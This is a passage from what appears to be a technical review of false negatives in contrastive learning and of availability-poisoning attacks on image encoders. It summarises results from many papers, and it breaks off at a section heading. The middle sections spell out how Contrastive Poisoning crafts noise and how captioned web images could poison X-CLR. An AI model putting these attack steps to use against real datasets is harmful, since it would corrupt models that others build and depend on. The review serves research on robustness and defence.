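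| f-MICL, Pearson | 1.4% | over 99.9% |
| f-MICL, Jensen-Shannon | 1.4% | 85% |
| I-Con, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 360% | 100% |
| I-Con with total variation | 89% | 89% |
| RINCE, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 47% | 89% |
| RINCE, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 7% | 89% |

f-MICL and RINCE weaken the near-copy relative to the positive, but mostly by weakening all negatives together. A separate weight on the whole repelling term, as Lee (2025), in *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives*, proposes, has the same effect. Among the negatives, the near-copy remains dominant in every row. The figures describe a single step from one arrangement, and each loss would lead the encoder to a different arrangement over a full training run.

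These papers evaluated their losses on clean data, and the RINCE paper also tested with random noise. An attacker doesn't choose pairs at random, so accuracy under random noise is weak evidence of resistance to poisoning.

X-CLR is missing from the table because its result depends on the near-copy's caption. A truthful caption removes the reason to push the near-copy away, but an attacker who plants a picture on the web can usually write its caption too. If the caption describes something unrelated, the near-copy's target falls to about 0.05% and the push returns to almost full strength. If the attacker instead captions a triggered picture "a photo of a truck", X-CLR pulls it towards every truck in the batch, even if the picture shows no truck. In SimCLR, the attacker needs a truck in the picture.

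Similarities computed without captions have related weaknesses. An image crafted to lie near a target in DINO's feature space could enter I-Con's neighbour graph as a positive. Some other methods take graded targets from a copy of the encoder being trained, and that copy learns from the same poisoned images. Labels from a trusted annotator would avoid these problems, but training would no longer be fully self-supervised.

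## Experiments that remove false negatives from clean data

Researchers have tested many ways of reducing the effect of false negatives in training without an attacker. The gains give a rough measure of how much harm natural false negatives do. Some methods adjust the loss on average, without deciding which negatives are false. Others pick out suspected false negatives and either drop them or treat them as positives.

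### The debiased loss

A random sample shares the anchor's class with some probability $\pi$, called the class prior. The average of $e^{s/\tau}$ over all samples is therefore a mixture of two averages, one over same-class samples with weight $\pi$ and one over true negatives with weight $1-\pi$. Chuang and colleagues rearranged this mixture to isolate the true negatives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{true neg.}}\left[e^{s/\tau}\right] = \frac{1}{1-\pi}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\left[e^{s/\tau}\right] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{same class}}\left[e^{s/\tau}\right]\right)$$

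Training can estimate the right-hand side without labels. The ordinary negatives give the average over all samples, and other views of the anchor stand in for same-class samples. The simplest version uses only the existing positive view. For each anchor, it adds up the terms of the $K$ negatives, subtracts $K\pi$ times the positive's term and divides by $1-\pi$:

$$G = \max\left\{\frac{1}{1-\pi}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau} - K\pi\, e^{s_+/\tau}\right),\ K e^{-1/\tau}\right\}$$

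$G$ then replaces the sum over negatives in InfoNCE. The lower limit $Ke^{-1/\tau}$ is the smallest sum that $K$ negatives can produce, and it prevents the loss from taking the logarithm of a negative number. The user has to choose $\pi$, which is $1/C$ for $C$ balanced classes.

This version does not change how the push is divided among the negatives. Let $R = \sum_j e^{(s_j - s_+)/\tau}$. InfoNCE equals $\log(1+R)$, and above the lower limit the debiased loss equals

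$$\log\left(1 + \frac{R - K\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

Both losses depend only on $R$ and rise with it, so their gradients point in the same direction for any anchor, and a false negative keeps its share of the repulsion. Debiasing only multiplies the anchor's whole gradient by $(1+R)/(1+R-(K+1)\pi)$. In the earlier example with one near-copy, this factor is about 2.5 at a temperature of 0.5 and $\pi = 0.1$. If the positive had a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the factor would be about 1.4. The correction therefore gives more weight to anchors whose positives are already close.

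At a temperature of 0.1, the subtraction in the same example gives a negative number, so the lower limit applies and almost no gradient remains. Chuang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.07 on ImageNet-100, and their estimate often fell below the limit. When it did, they used the ordinary loss instead, so the correction was often inactive at a temperature where close false negatives have a strong effect.

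With $\pi = 0.01$, the true value for 100 balanced classes, the debiased loss raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 73.6% to 74.6%. On STL-10, it beat SimCLR by up to 4.3 points at a temperature of 0.5. In the sentence experiments, the debiased loss with $\pi = 0.01$ raised accuracy on product reviews from 81.3% to 82.9% but lowered accuracy on film reviews from 76.8% to 76.2%.

Using several extra views per anchor improved results further, beating a SimCLR encoder trained for 50% longer. These views do change the direction of the gradient, because training now pulls the anchor towards each of them. Huynh and colleagues note that this resembles multi-crop training, which adds more views of each image as positives. Part of the gain may come from the additional positives.

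The loss also uses the same $\pi$ for every anchor. In the Mars rover images, one of 19 classes makes up 35% of the data, so a single value of 1/19 would correct far too little for that class and too much for rare ones. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) lets $\pi$ vary by anchor.

### Hard-negative reweighting

Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, kept this correction but gave more weight to negatives close to the anchor. They multiply each negative's term in the sum by

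$$\omega_j = \frac{e^{\beta s_j/\tau}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\beta s_i/\tau}}$$

and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. The number $\beta \geq 0$ sets the emphasis, and $\beta = 0$ gives the debiased loss. With $\beta = 1$ and a temperature of 0.5, a negative at a similarity of 0.9 contributes about 37 times as much to the sum as a negative at 0, compared with 6 times in InfoNCE.

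The closest negatives are also the most likely to share the anchor's class, so reweighting gives false negatives more weight too, but accuracy still rose. On TinyImageNet, SimCLR reached 53.4%, the debiased loss 53.7% and the reweighted loss 57.0%. With 510 negatives, reweighting beat SimCLR by 3 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.3 points on STL-10, and beat debiasing alone by 1.9 and 3.2 points, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the gain was slight and disappeared as the number of negatives grew.

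Very large values of $\beta$ reduced accuracy. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to false negatives that the correction misses, because views of a single image poorly represent its whole class. To test this, they used labels to draw positives from the anchor's class, and accuracy then rose with $\beta$ until it levelled off. However, same-class positives also pull each class together directly, which could make false negatives harmless even without a better correction, as in the theorem by Awasthi and colleagues. The test does not separate these two effects.

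Pushing images of the same class apart does not always reduce accuracy. On STL-10, images of the same class were less similar in the reweighted encoder than in SimCLR's, but so were images of different classes, and the two ranges of similarity overlapped less. This separation helps a classifier even if each class is more spread out.

### False Negative Cancellation

Huynh and colleagues tried to identify the false negatives themselves. Their method, False Negative Cancellation (FNC), works as follows:

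1. Make several extra views of the anchor's image, called support views.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between each negative and each support view.
3. Score each negative by its highest similarity to any support view.
4. Flag a fixed number of top-scoring negatives, optionally requiring a minimum score.
5. Drop the flagged negatives from the loss (elimination) or treat them as additional positives (attraction).

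Support views help because a single crop may show only part of an object. A negative that shows a dog's fur may look unlike a crop of the anchor dog's head but very similar to another crop of its body. If $F$ is the set of flagged negatives and $Z$ is the InfoNCE denominator, the two losses are

$$\ell_{\text{elim}} = -\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_{j\notin F}e^{s_j/\tau}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{attr}} = -\frac{1}{1+|F|}\sum_{i\,\in\,\{+\}\cup F}\log\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{Z}$$

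Unlike the simplest debiased loss, elimination can remove one specific negative. In the worked example at a temperature of 0.1, flagging the near-copy would remove 89% of the total push.

After 100 epochs on ImageNet, SimCLR reached 66.4% accuracy, elimination 67.4% and attraction 68.2%. In another test, dropping only two of the 8,190 negatives per anchor raised accuracy by up to one percentage point. A balanced batch of that size contains about eight false negatives per anchor, so this result fits the idea that a few very close negatives cause much of the harm.

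By the end of training, about 40% of the flagged negatives had the same label as the anchor, compared with 0.1% for negatives chosen at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Attraction helped even though most flagged negatives came from other classes. Some of these may still have been useful positives, because ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds of dog. But attraction depended more than elimination on good detection. When Huynh and colleagues compared negatives only with the anchor and not with support views, attraction did worse than plain SimCLR, while elimination still helped.

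The most prominent FNC result is a gain of 5.8 points over the previous best method, SimCLR v2, after fine-tuning the encoder on 1% of ImageNet's labels (63.7% against 57.9%). This figure overstates FNC's contribution, because the model also used multi-crop training and a momentum encoder. In shorter runs evaluated with a linear probe, those two additions raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.2%, and attraction raised it further to 71.4%. The full model reached 74.4% after 1,000 epochs, about the same as the 74.3% of BYOL, which uses no negatives.

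### Incremental detection by clustering

FNC scores each negative by its similarity to one anchor. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental False Negative Detection for Contrastive Learning*, grouped the whole training set instead. Their method, IFND, has these steps:

1. After every epoch, divide all images into clusters by running k-means on their embeddings.
2. Use each image's cluster as a provisional label.
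3. Measure confidence in that label with a softmax over the image's similarities to all cluster centres.
4. Accept only the most confident labels, raising the accepted share steadily from 0% to 100% over the course of training.
5. Drop every negative whose accepted label matches the anchor's.

On ImageNet they did this with 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 clusters and averaged the losses, since the right number of classes is unknown without labels. The gradual schedule in step 4 matters because early clusters are unreliable. On CIFAR-100 they compared several schedules:

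| Use of the cluster labels | False negatives detected | True negatives misidentified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| All from the start, elimination | 31.7% | 0.91% | 71.3% |
| All after epoch 100 of 1,000, elimination | 40.0% | 0.58% | 73.1% |
| Steadily rising share, elimination | 43.3% | 0.35% | 74.0% |
| Steadily rising share, attraction | 28.6% | 1.09% | 70.2% |

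There are 99 true negatives for every false one, so misidentifying even a small percentage of them means that many of the dropped negatives are true. Even with the best schedule, only about 55% of the dropped negatives were false. When all labels counted from the start, the figure was about 26%, and accuracy hardly changed. Dropping a true negative does little harm when so many others remain. With attraction, only about 21% of the images pulled towards the anchor belonged to its class, and accuracy fell below that of ordinary training. Mistakes under attraction also compound, because pulling two unrelated images together makes them more likely to share a cluster in the next epoch.

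On ImageNet, IFND reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for MoCo v2, an improved version of MoCo, trained with the same batch size and for the same length. This 2.2-point gain exceeds the 0.6 points that Cai and colleagues gained from the same starting accuracy by using labels to delete every same-class negative. IFND may have benefited from dropping similar images of neighbouring classes, or the difference may come from other training details.

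### Why the gap grows with the number of classes

Chen, Hung and colleagues also compared SimCLR with the supervised contrastive loss (SupCon), which uses labels to treat all images of the anchor's class as positives. To vary the number of classes, they grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes into broader ones using WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning.

| Dataset | Classes | SimCLR | IFND | SupCon | SupCon's lead over SimCLR | Reduction in errors |
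|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.2% | 95.1% | 95.9% | 1.7 points | 29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 71.5% | 74.0% | 76.2% | 4.7 points | 16% |
| ImageNet | 9 | 93.9% | 95.2% | 96.1% | 2.2 points | 36% |
| ImageNet | 36 | 86.0% | 87.5% | 89.2% | 3.2 points | 23% |
| ImageNet | 206 | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.3% | 4.0 points | 16% |
| ImageNet | 486 | 71.6% | 73.8% | 76.3% | 4.7 points | 17% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 65.1% | 68.4% | 71.5% | 6.4 points | 18% |

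With 1,000 classes, IFND closed 51.7% of the gap. Chen, Hung and colleagues concluded that false negatives do more harm when there are more classes, even though false negatives become rarer. This conflicts with the collision bounds, in which the penalty shrinks as the number of classes grows.

The conclusion depends partly on how the benefit is measured. With nine classes, SimCLR made few mistakes, so SupCon had little room to improve on it. The last column, calculated from the reported figures, shows the percentage of SimCLR's errors that SupCon eliminated. By this measure, the benefit was largest with nine classes and varied little between 206 and 1,000 classes.

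SupCon also gets more information from finer labels. A label carries about three bits when there are nine equally common classes, and about ten bits when there are 1,000. SimCLR uses no labels, so regrouping the same images doesn't change which pairs it pushes apart, how strongly it does so, or the encoder it learns. The growing gap therefore reflects changes in SupCon's training and in the final classification task.

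False negatives could still do more harm per pair when classes are narrow. If "animal" is a single class, a lizard is a false negative for a dog, but the two look different, so the push between them is weak. If each breed is a class, the few false negatives look much like the anchor and are pushed away strongly. Pushing apart two dogs of one breed also discourages the model from encoding the fine details they share, which it needs to tell breeds apart. The gain from dropping two negatives in FNC fits this explanation, but neither experiment measured it directly.

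### Separating removal from attraction

SupCon pulls same-class images together as well as no longer pushing them apart, so its lead over SimCLR gives no direct measure of the harm from false negatives. A fairer test uses labels only to choose the negatives and leaves the positive pairs alone. Chuang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy improved. On ImageNet, the size of the gain depended heavily on how the labels were used:

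| Use of ImageNet's labels | Without labels | With labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete same-class negatives (Cai and colleagues, $\tau = 0.2$) | 67.5% | 68.1% | 0.6 |
| Delete same-class negatives (Cai and colleagues, $\tau = 0.07$) | 64.8% | 66.6% | 1.8 |
| SupCon (Chen, Hung and colleagues) | 65.1% | 71.5% | 6.4 |
| FNC with attraction (Huynh and colleagues) | 66.4% | 74.6% | 8.2 |

The training set-ups differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But the gains from attraction are several times larger than those from deletion alone, which suggests that most of SupCon's advantage comes from its extra positives.

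Alkhalefi, Leontidis and Zhong (2025), in *The Impact of Semantic Pairs on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, studied the positives separately. They hand-picked 29,359 pairs of ImageNet photographs, each showing two different objects of the same class, such as two tow trucks in different places. They trained one set of encoders on these pairs and another on pairs of views of single images, with the same classes, number of pairs and training schedule. The encoders trained on the hand-picked pairs did better on new datasets and in object detection. According to the paper, two trucks with different backgrounds share little besides being trucks, so the encoder learns to ignore the background.

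The benefit also appeared in methods that don't use negatives, so removing false negatives cannot explain it there. SimCLR gained the most, possibly because same-class positives, besides their other benefits, counteract the push from false negatives. The study's classes were chosen partly because they also occur in the test datasets, which may have increased the gains.

### Graphs and chest X-rays

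Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to graphs, such as networks of papers linked by citations, in *InfoNCE is a Free Lunch for Semantically guided Graph Contrastive Learning*. The encoder produces a vector for each node, and a positive pair is the same node in two altered copies of the graph. They argue that all other pairs are unlabelled rather than negative, because it is not known whether the two nodes are alike. This makes training a case of positive-unlabelled learning, the branch of statistics behind the debiased loss.

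IFL-GCL first trains with ordinary InfoNCE. At regular intervals it then computes the similarity of every pair of nodes and treats pairs above a threshold as new positives. The loss adds a term for each new positive, with a larger weight for more similar pairs. The method uses InfoNCE's scores as estimates of the density ratio described earlier. It also assumes that if one pair is more likely than another to be truly alike, it is also more likely to occur as a positive pair in training.

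Wang and colleagues added this correction to two earlier methods and tested each on nine datasets. Accuracy rose in all 18 comparisons, but by less than two points in 15 of them. The largest gain, from 52.4% to 61.4%, was on a dataset where results varied widely, with standard deviations of 4 to 6 points. On the two datasets they examined more closely, the proportion of new positives with matching labels rose early in training and then fell, so training for longer can make detection worse.

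False negatives are unusually easy to find in chest X-ray data. Radiologists write the same statements about many patients, such as "The lungs are clear". A model trained to match X-rays with sentences treats that sentence from one patient's report as a negative for every other patient in the batch, including those with clear lungs. *SentZero* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn reports into short standard sentences. It counted an image and a sentence from another patient's report as a false negative pair if the image's own report contained the same sentence. This detection compares text, so it doesn't depend on how good the encoder is.

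SentZero leaves the contrastive loss unchanged and adds a small second loss. The image encoder divides each X-ray into 1,369 patches. For every false negative pair, the second loss pulls only the 20% of patches most similar to the sentence towards it. Yoon and colleagues compared SentZero with simpler corrections. Classification scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The location score is the share of cases in which the model pointed to the right part of the image.

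| Treatment of false negatives | Open-I, classification | PadChest, classification | ChestX-Det10, location |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.886 | 0.863 | 71.2% |
| Drop them | 0.882 | 0.864 | 69.2% |
| Treat them as positives | 0.849 | 0.790 | 51.4% |
| Attract matching patches | 0.889 | 0.861 | 73.2% |

Dropping the false negatives lowered the score on five of seven benchmarks, usually slightly. Treating them as positives lowered it on six, often by a lot. Attracting patches raised it on five. These runs used a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the results weaken the assumption that removing false negatives always helps if detection is good enough. Two patients can share the statement "There is opacity" while their X-rays differ in most other ways, so pulling the whole image towards the sentence may erase useful distinctions.

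### Sensitivity to altered test images

The experiments so far measured accuracy on ordinary images. Gupta and colleagues asked whether false negatives also make an encoder easier to fool with adversarial examples, which are test images with small changes chosen to cause a mistake. Unlike poisoning, this attack leaves the training data unchanged.

They argue that false negatives leave many images close to the border with another class. Because all images push one another apart, each class spreads across its whole region of the sphere instead of gathering at its centre. The effect is strong in a sphere with many dimensions because most of a region's area lies near its edge.

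The argument leaves out how far an embedding moves when the pixels change. An image's risk depends on this movement as well as on its distance from a border, so an image near a border can be safer than one far from any border if the encoder reacts much less to small changes in it.

The encoders trained to test this claim had the same architecture and similar settings. FGSM changes every pixel once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. AutoAttack combines four stronger attacks. The fractions are the largest change allowed per pixel, on a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white.

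| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | FGSM, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 29.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| SupCon | 95.5% | 38.8% | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| SimCLR | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.4% | 13.7% |
| SimCLR with FNC | 94.9% | 28.6% | 16.3% | 14.7% |
| SimCLR with IFND | 95.1% | 29.2% | 18.8% | 15.1% |
| SimCLR with adaptive cancellation | 93.5% | 33.6% | 24.9% | 19.3% |

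SimCLR was the easiest to fool, including on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, however, supervised training with cross-entropy resisted most attacks better than SupCon, even though SupCon is designed to cluster each class tightly, so tight classes are not the only influence on robustness. Comparing SimCLR with SupCon also doesn't isolate the effect of removing false negatives, because SupCon also pulls examples of the same class together.

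Encoders trained without labels or negatives provide a better check. Gupta and colleagues tested published ImageNet encoders, including SwAV, which assigns images to clusters of roughly equal size.

| Encoder | Uses negatives | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 0.25/255 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | – | 76.7% | 16.2% | 79% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | Yes | 69.0% | 4.4% | 94% |
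| ResNet-50, SwAV | No | 75.3% | 10.8% | 86% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | No | 74.6% | 17.3% | 77% |
| Transformer, supervised | – | 81.1% | 47.0% | 42% |
| Transformer, MoCo v3 | Yes | 76.7% | 27.9% | 64% |
| Transformer, DINO | No | 78.0% | 51.5% | 34% |

BYOL and DINO held up about as well as the supervised encoders or better, which supports the claim that negatives are responsible. SwAV is weaker support because it uses no negatives but still lost more accuracy than the supervised encoder. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to its equal-sized clusters, which also spread images over the sphere. If they are right, the direct cause is the even spread, and false negatives are only one way to produce it. DINO's advantage also disappeared under a stronger FGSM attack of 1/255, where its accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 43.4% for the supervised transformer. The encoders also differ in other ways,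 such as image transformations and length of training.

The most direct evidence comes from the paper's own correction, adaptive cancellation, which uses no labels and drops negatives whose similarity to the anchor exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.99, when similarities are still unreliable, and falls to 0.7 during training. This closed 53% to 63% of the gap in accuracy between SimCLR and SupCon, depending on the attack. It closed 58% to 72% by the paper's measure, which is the relative drop from each encoder's accuracy on unaltered images.

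However, adaptive cancellation drops all very close negatives, whether or not they share the anchor's class. FNC and IFND gave higher accuracy on unaltered images but recovered much less under attack, so robustness did not depend only on how much a correction improved the encoder. Dropping the closest negatives also trains the encoder less strongly to tell very similar images apart, as a higher temperature does, and this alone could make it less sensitive to small changes. A run that used labels to delete only same-class negatives and left the positives unchanged would separate these explanations, but the published comparison does not include one.

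The benefit is also limited to weak attacks. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, a common test strength for CIFAR-10, the accuracy of both SupCon and SimCLR fell to 0%. Resisting such attacks requires adversarial training, in which the encoder learns from altered images. RoCL, one such method, reached 40.8% at that strength, and adding adaptive cancellation raised its accuracy to 43.1%.

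## Experiments that poison the whole training set

Deleting false negatives from clean training data without changing the positive pairs improves accuracy by only a few percentage points, but availability attacks can cut accuracy by half or more. Most of these attacks add faint noise to every training image. Researchers have tried them on methods with and without negatives, which directly tests whether false negatives cause the drop in accuracy.

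### Why noise made for supervised learning fails

The first attacks of this kind used two basic methods against classifiers trained with labels. To make "unlearnable examples", the attacker alternates between training a classifier and adjusting the noise to lower the classifier's loss. The noise then predicts the label, so a network trained on these images learns the noise and little about the pictures. In "adversarial poisoning", the attacker trains a classifier on clean images and computes noise that makes that classifier mistake each image for another class. The victim's network learns to link the noise's misleading features with the original labels and fails on clean images.

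In *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, He, Zha and Katabi (2022) tested both on CIFAR-10. The three contrastive methods reached about 92% accuracy on clean images.

| Noise | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable examples | 19.9% | 91.3% | 90.9% | 91.6% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 8.7% | 81.5% | 80.3% | 78.6% |

They attribute the difference to labels. Noise made for a classifier forms clusters that match the classes, but contrastive training doesn't use class labels. A pattern that marks every cat doesn't help an encoder find the second view of one particular cat, because the other cats in the batch carry a similar pattern.

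The image transformations are a second obstacle. Supervised training on CIFAR-10 usually shifts and flips the images, whereas contrastive training also changes their colours and turns some of them grey. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) computed unlearnable examples while applying these stronger transformations one at a time. Adding greyscale alone lowered SimCLR's accuracy from 83.5% to 58.7%, while adding stronger colour changes alone lowered it to 79.4%. The older noise therefore seems to fail partly because greyscale conversion weakens it.

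### How Contrastive Poisoning works

He and colleagues designed an attack for contrastive training itself, which they call Contrastive Poisoning. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{CL}}\left(f_\theta;\ \{x_i + \delta(x_i)\}\right)\right] \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert\delta(x)\rVert_\infty \leq \frac{8}{255}$$

where $\delta(x)$ is the noise added to image $x$, $f_\theta$ is an encoder with weights $\theta$, and $L_{\text{CL}}$ is the contrastive loss on a batch. The limit means that no colour value in any pixel changes by more than 8/255, about 3% of the full range, so people hardly notice the noise. The attacker proceeds as follows:

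1. Train the encoder on the noisy images for 100 steps.
2. Freeze the encoder and adjust the noise on 100 batches, taking five small steps on each batch in the direction that lowers the loss. Cut back any change that exceeds the limit.
3. Repeat both stages 600 times.
4. Discard the encoder and release the noisy images.

The attacker lowers the loss by adding noise that makes the contrastive task easy. The victim's encoder can then solve the task by recognising the noise, so training does little to teach it what the pictures show.

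The victim crops and recolours each image after the attacker adds the noise. To find noise that still works after these transformations, the attacker computes the gradient through them. Brightening an image, for example, multiplies every pixel by some factor, so the gradient for each pixel is multiplied by the same factor. A crop passes the gradient to the pixels it keeps, and the other pixels get a gradient of zero.

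For MoCo and BYOL, the attacker also adjusts the noise using gradients through the second encoder, which is a slow moving average of the first. Normal training sends no gradient through this encoder, and the attacker still doesn't use gradients to update its weights. Including these gradients made the attack much stronger. MoCo's accuracy fell to 55.1% with them and 74.8% without them, while BYOL's fell to 59.6% with them and 79.9% without them.

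The steps above give each image its own noise. In a class-wise variant, all images of a class share one pattern, so the attacker needs labels.

### How much damage it does

In the main tests, the attacker altered every training image and used the same contrastive method as the victim. The victim trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on these images. He et al. then evaluated the encoder with a linear probe trained on clean, labelled images.

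| Dataset and method | Clean | Random noise | Noise per image | Noise per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 91.8% | 90.4% | 44.9% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo | 91.8% | 90.1% | 55.1% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 92.2% | 90.7% | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 63.6% | 58.5% | 19.9% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-100, MoCo | 65.2% | 59.8% | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100, BYOL | 65.3% | 61.0% | 41.9% | 39.2% |
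| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 69.3% | 67.5% | 48.2% | 55.6% |

Random noise of the same strength did little harm, so the damage comes from the pattern. But even the worst-hit encoders stayed well above chance accuracy, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other two datasets.

The damage carries over to other tasks. A SimCLR encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 reached 43.1% accuracy on STL-10, compared with 78.2% for one trained on clean CIFAR-10, although the probe used clean STL-10 images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.2% to 16.7%. An encoder trained on poisoned ImageNet-100 lost 12.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.2 points on STL-10.

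An attacker may not know which method the victim will use. Per-image noise computed with SimCLR worked poorly against MoCo (82.0% accuracy) and BYOL (85.4%). Class-wise noise computed with BYOL did better, reducing accuracy to between 57% and 62% for all three methods. The choice of network mattered less, since per-image noise computed with a ResNet-18 reduced SimCLR's accuracy to between 35% and 49% on four other architectures.

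### Are false negatives the cause?

He and colleagues trained SimCLR on images with class-wise noise and tracked alignment (how close two views of an image lie) and uniformity (how evenly all images spread). Alignment was far better on the poisoned images than on clean ones. After training, two views of a poisoned image had nearly identical representations, while two views of a clean image could be as far apart as unrelated vectors. The encoder had learned to match the noise instead of the content. Per-image noise produced an even larger difference in alignment. The researchers concluded that the noise works mainly by giving the encoder a shortcut to alignment, which concerns positive pairs.

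The BYOL results support the same conclusion. BYOL uses no negatives, so false negatives cannot explain why its accuracy fell from 92.2% to 56.9%. The attacker doesn't need negatives to compute effective noise either. Class-wise noise computed with BYOL reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 60.7%, while class-wise noise computed with SimCLR itself reduced it only to 68.0%.

However, SimCLR's lowest accuracy was below BYOL's, so negatives might still add to the damage. SimSiam, which has neither negatives nor a moving-average encoder, helps to separate the two features. Wang and colleagues and Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, both reran Contrastive Poisoning on CIFAR-10 with per-image noise computed with SimCLR:

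| Victim | Negatives | Moving-average encoder | Accuracy, Wang and colleagues | Accuracy, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Yes | No | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| SimSiam | No | No | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| MoCo | Yes | Yes | 69.3% | 78.7% |
| BYOL | No | Yes | 79.5% | 87.3% |

The methods without a moving-average encoder did worst, whether or not they used negatives. MoCo did about nine or ten points worse than BYOL, so negatives may have had a small effect. But the attacker had optimised this noise against InfoNCE, which MoCo also uses, and that alone could explain the difference. On CIFAR-100, MoCo did better than BYOL in Wang and colleagues' tests but worse in Liu and colleagues'.

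The gradient also casts doubt on the false-negative explanation. Contrastive Poisoning lowers the loss, which raises the positive's share of the softmax and weakens the total push from the negatives, including false ones. An attack through false negatives would instead raise the loss by planting negatives very close to the anchor. The SimCLR runs also used a temperature of 0.5, at which even a very close false negative receives little weight.

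Class-wise noise gives all images of a class the same pattern, which should make false negatives look more alike and repel each other more strongly. If this repulsion were the main cause of damage, class-wise noise should hurt SimCLR more than per-image noise, but it hurt SimCLR less. This is only a rough check, because ten shared patterns give the attacker much less freedom than 50,000 separate ones.

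On the images that reduced SimCLR to 38.7% accuracy, the supervised contrastive loss kept 94.2% and an ordinary classifier, which uses no contrastive loss, kept 93.8%. The supervised contrastive loss has no false negatives, so its result seems to favour the false-negative explanation. But its extra positives could explain its resistance instead, because they train the model to match different images of a class, and the images' separate noise patterns don't help with that.

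Liu and colleagues then built an attack, Transferable Poisoning, that alternates between lowering a contrastive loss and lowering a supervised one. It reduced the accuracy of models trained with the supervised contrastive loss to 41.7%, so contrastive training can fail badly even when labels are used to remove all false negatives.

### Alignment and uniformity gaps

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of 16 earlier attacks on SimCLR. For an encoder trained on poisoned images, they defined

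$$\text{AG} = \mathcal{A}(\text{clean}) - \mathcal{A}(\text{poisoned}), \qquad \text{UG} = \mathcal{U}(\text{clean}) - \mathcal{U}(\text{poisoned})$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ are the alignment and uniformity losses, for which lower is better. A positive alignment gap (AG) means that views of a clean image lie further apart than views of a poisoned one. A positive uniformity gap (UG) means that the encoder spreads clean images less evenly than poisoned ones.

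Ten of the attacks left SimCLR above 86%, and neither gap exceeded 0.13 for any of them. The other six had larger gaps:

| Attack | Alignment gap | Uniformity gap | SimCLR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable examples (for comparison) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 89.0% |
| Adversarial poisoning, targeted | 0.18 | 0.44 | 48.4% |
| Adversarial poisoning, untargeted | 0.17 | 0.77 | 41.5% |
| SEP (adversarial poisoning from several checkpoints) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 37.3% |
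| TUE (contrastive noise that also separates classes) | 0.30 | 0.76 | 48.1% |
| Contrastive Poisoning | 0.55 | 0.87 | 38.7% |
| Transferable Poisoning | 0.52 | 0.82 | 31.4% |

Contrastive Poisoning has large gaps in both alignment and uniformity. We can't tell from the gaps which effect is larger, because alignment averages squared distances and uniformity is a logarithm, which puts them on different scales. We would expect a uniformity gap if the encoder spreads images out by their noise, since clean images would bunch together once the noise is gone. InfoNCE's negative term spreads the images, so it may well contribute to the gap. But this spreading involves all pairs of images, so the gap isn't evidence about false negatives in particular.

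Across all 16 attacks, SimCLR's accuracy had a correlation of −0.82 with the alignment gap and −0.88 with the uniformity gap. Much of this reflects the difference between effective and ineffective attacks. Among the six effective attacks in the table, the correlations were only −0.61 and −0.17. Six attacks are too few to say which gap matters more, but SEP had the second-lowest accuracy despite having the smallest uniformity gap of the six.

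The contrastive half of Liu and colleagues' attack minimises a weighted sum of the alignment and uniformity losses. They varied the weights from 3:1 in favour of alignment to 1:3, but didn't test either loss alone. SimCLR's accuracy barely changed, staying between 34.0% and 36.4%. More weight on uniformity made the attack somewhat stronger against MoCo, but also against SimSiam, which has no negatives.

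In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) made a third measurement, in supervised learning. They dispute the common view that unlearnable noise is just a simple shortcut to the label. Linear classifiers trained on such images still reach over 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while deep networks can fall to about 10%, and some effective noise isn't linearly separable by class. They found that effective attacks reduce the mutual information between a network's features for clean and poisoned images, and that larger reductions tend to go with larger losses of accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.78). Like the gaps, this suggests that poisoning works when what the network learns from poisoned images doesn't carry over to clean ones.

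### AUE and AAP: one noise for both kinds of training

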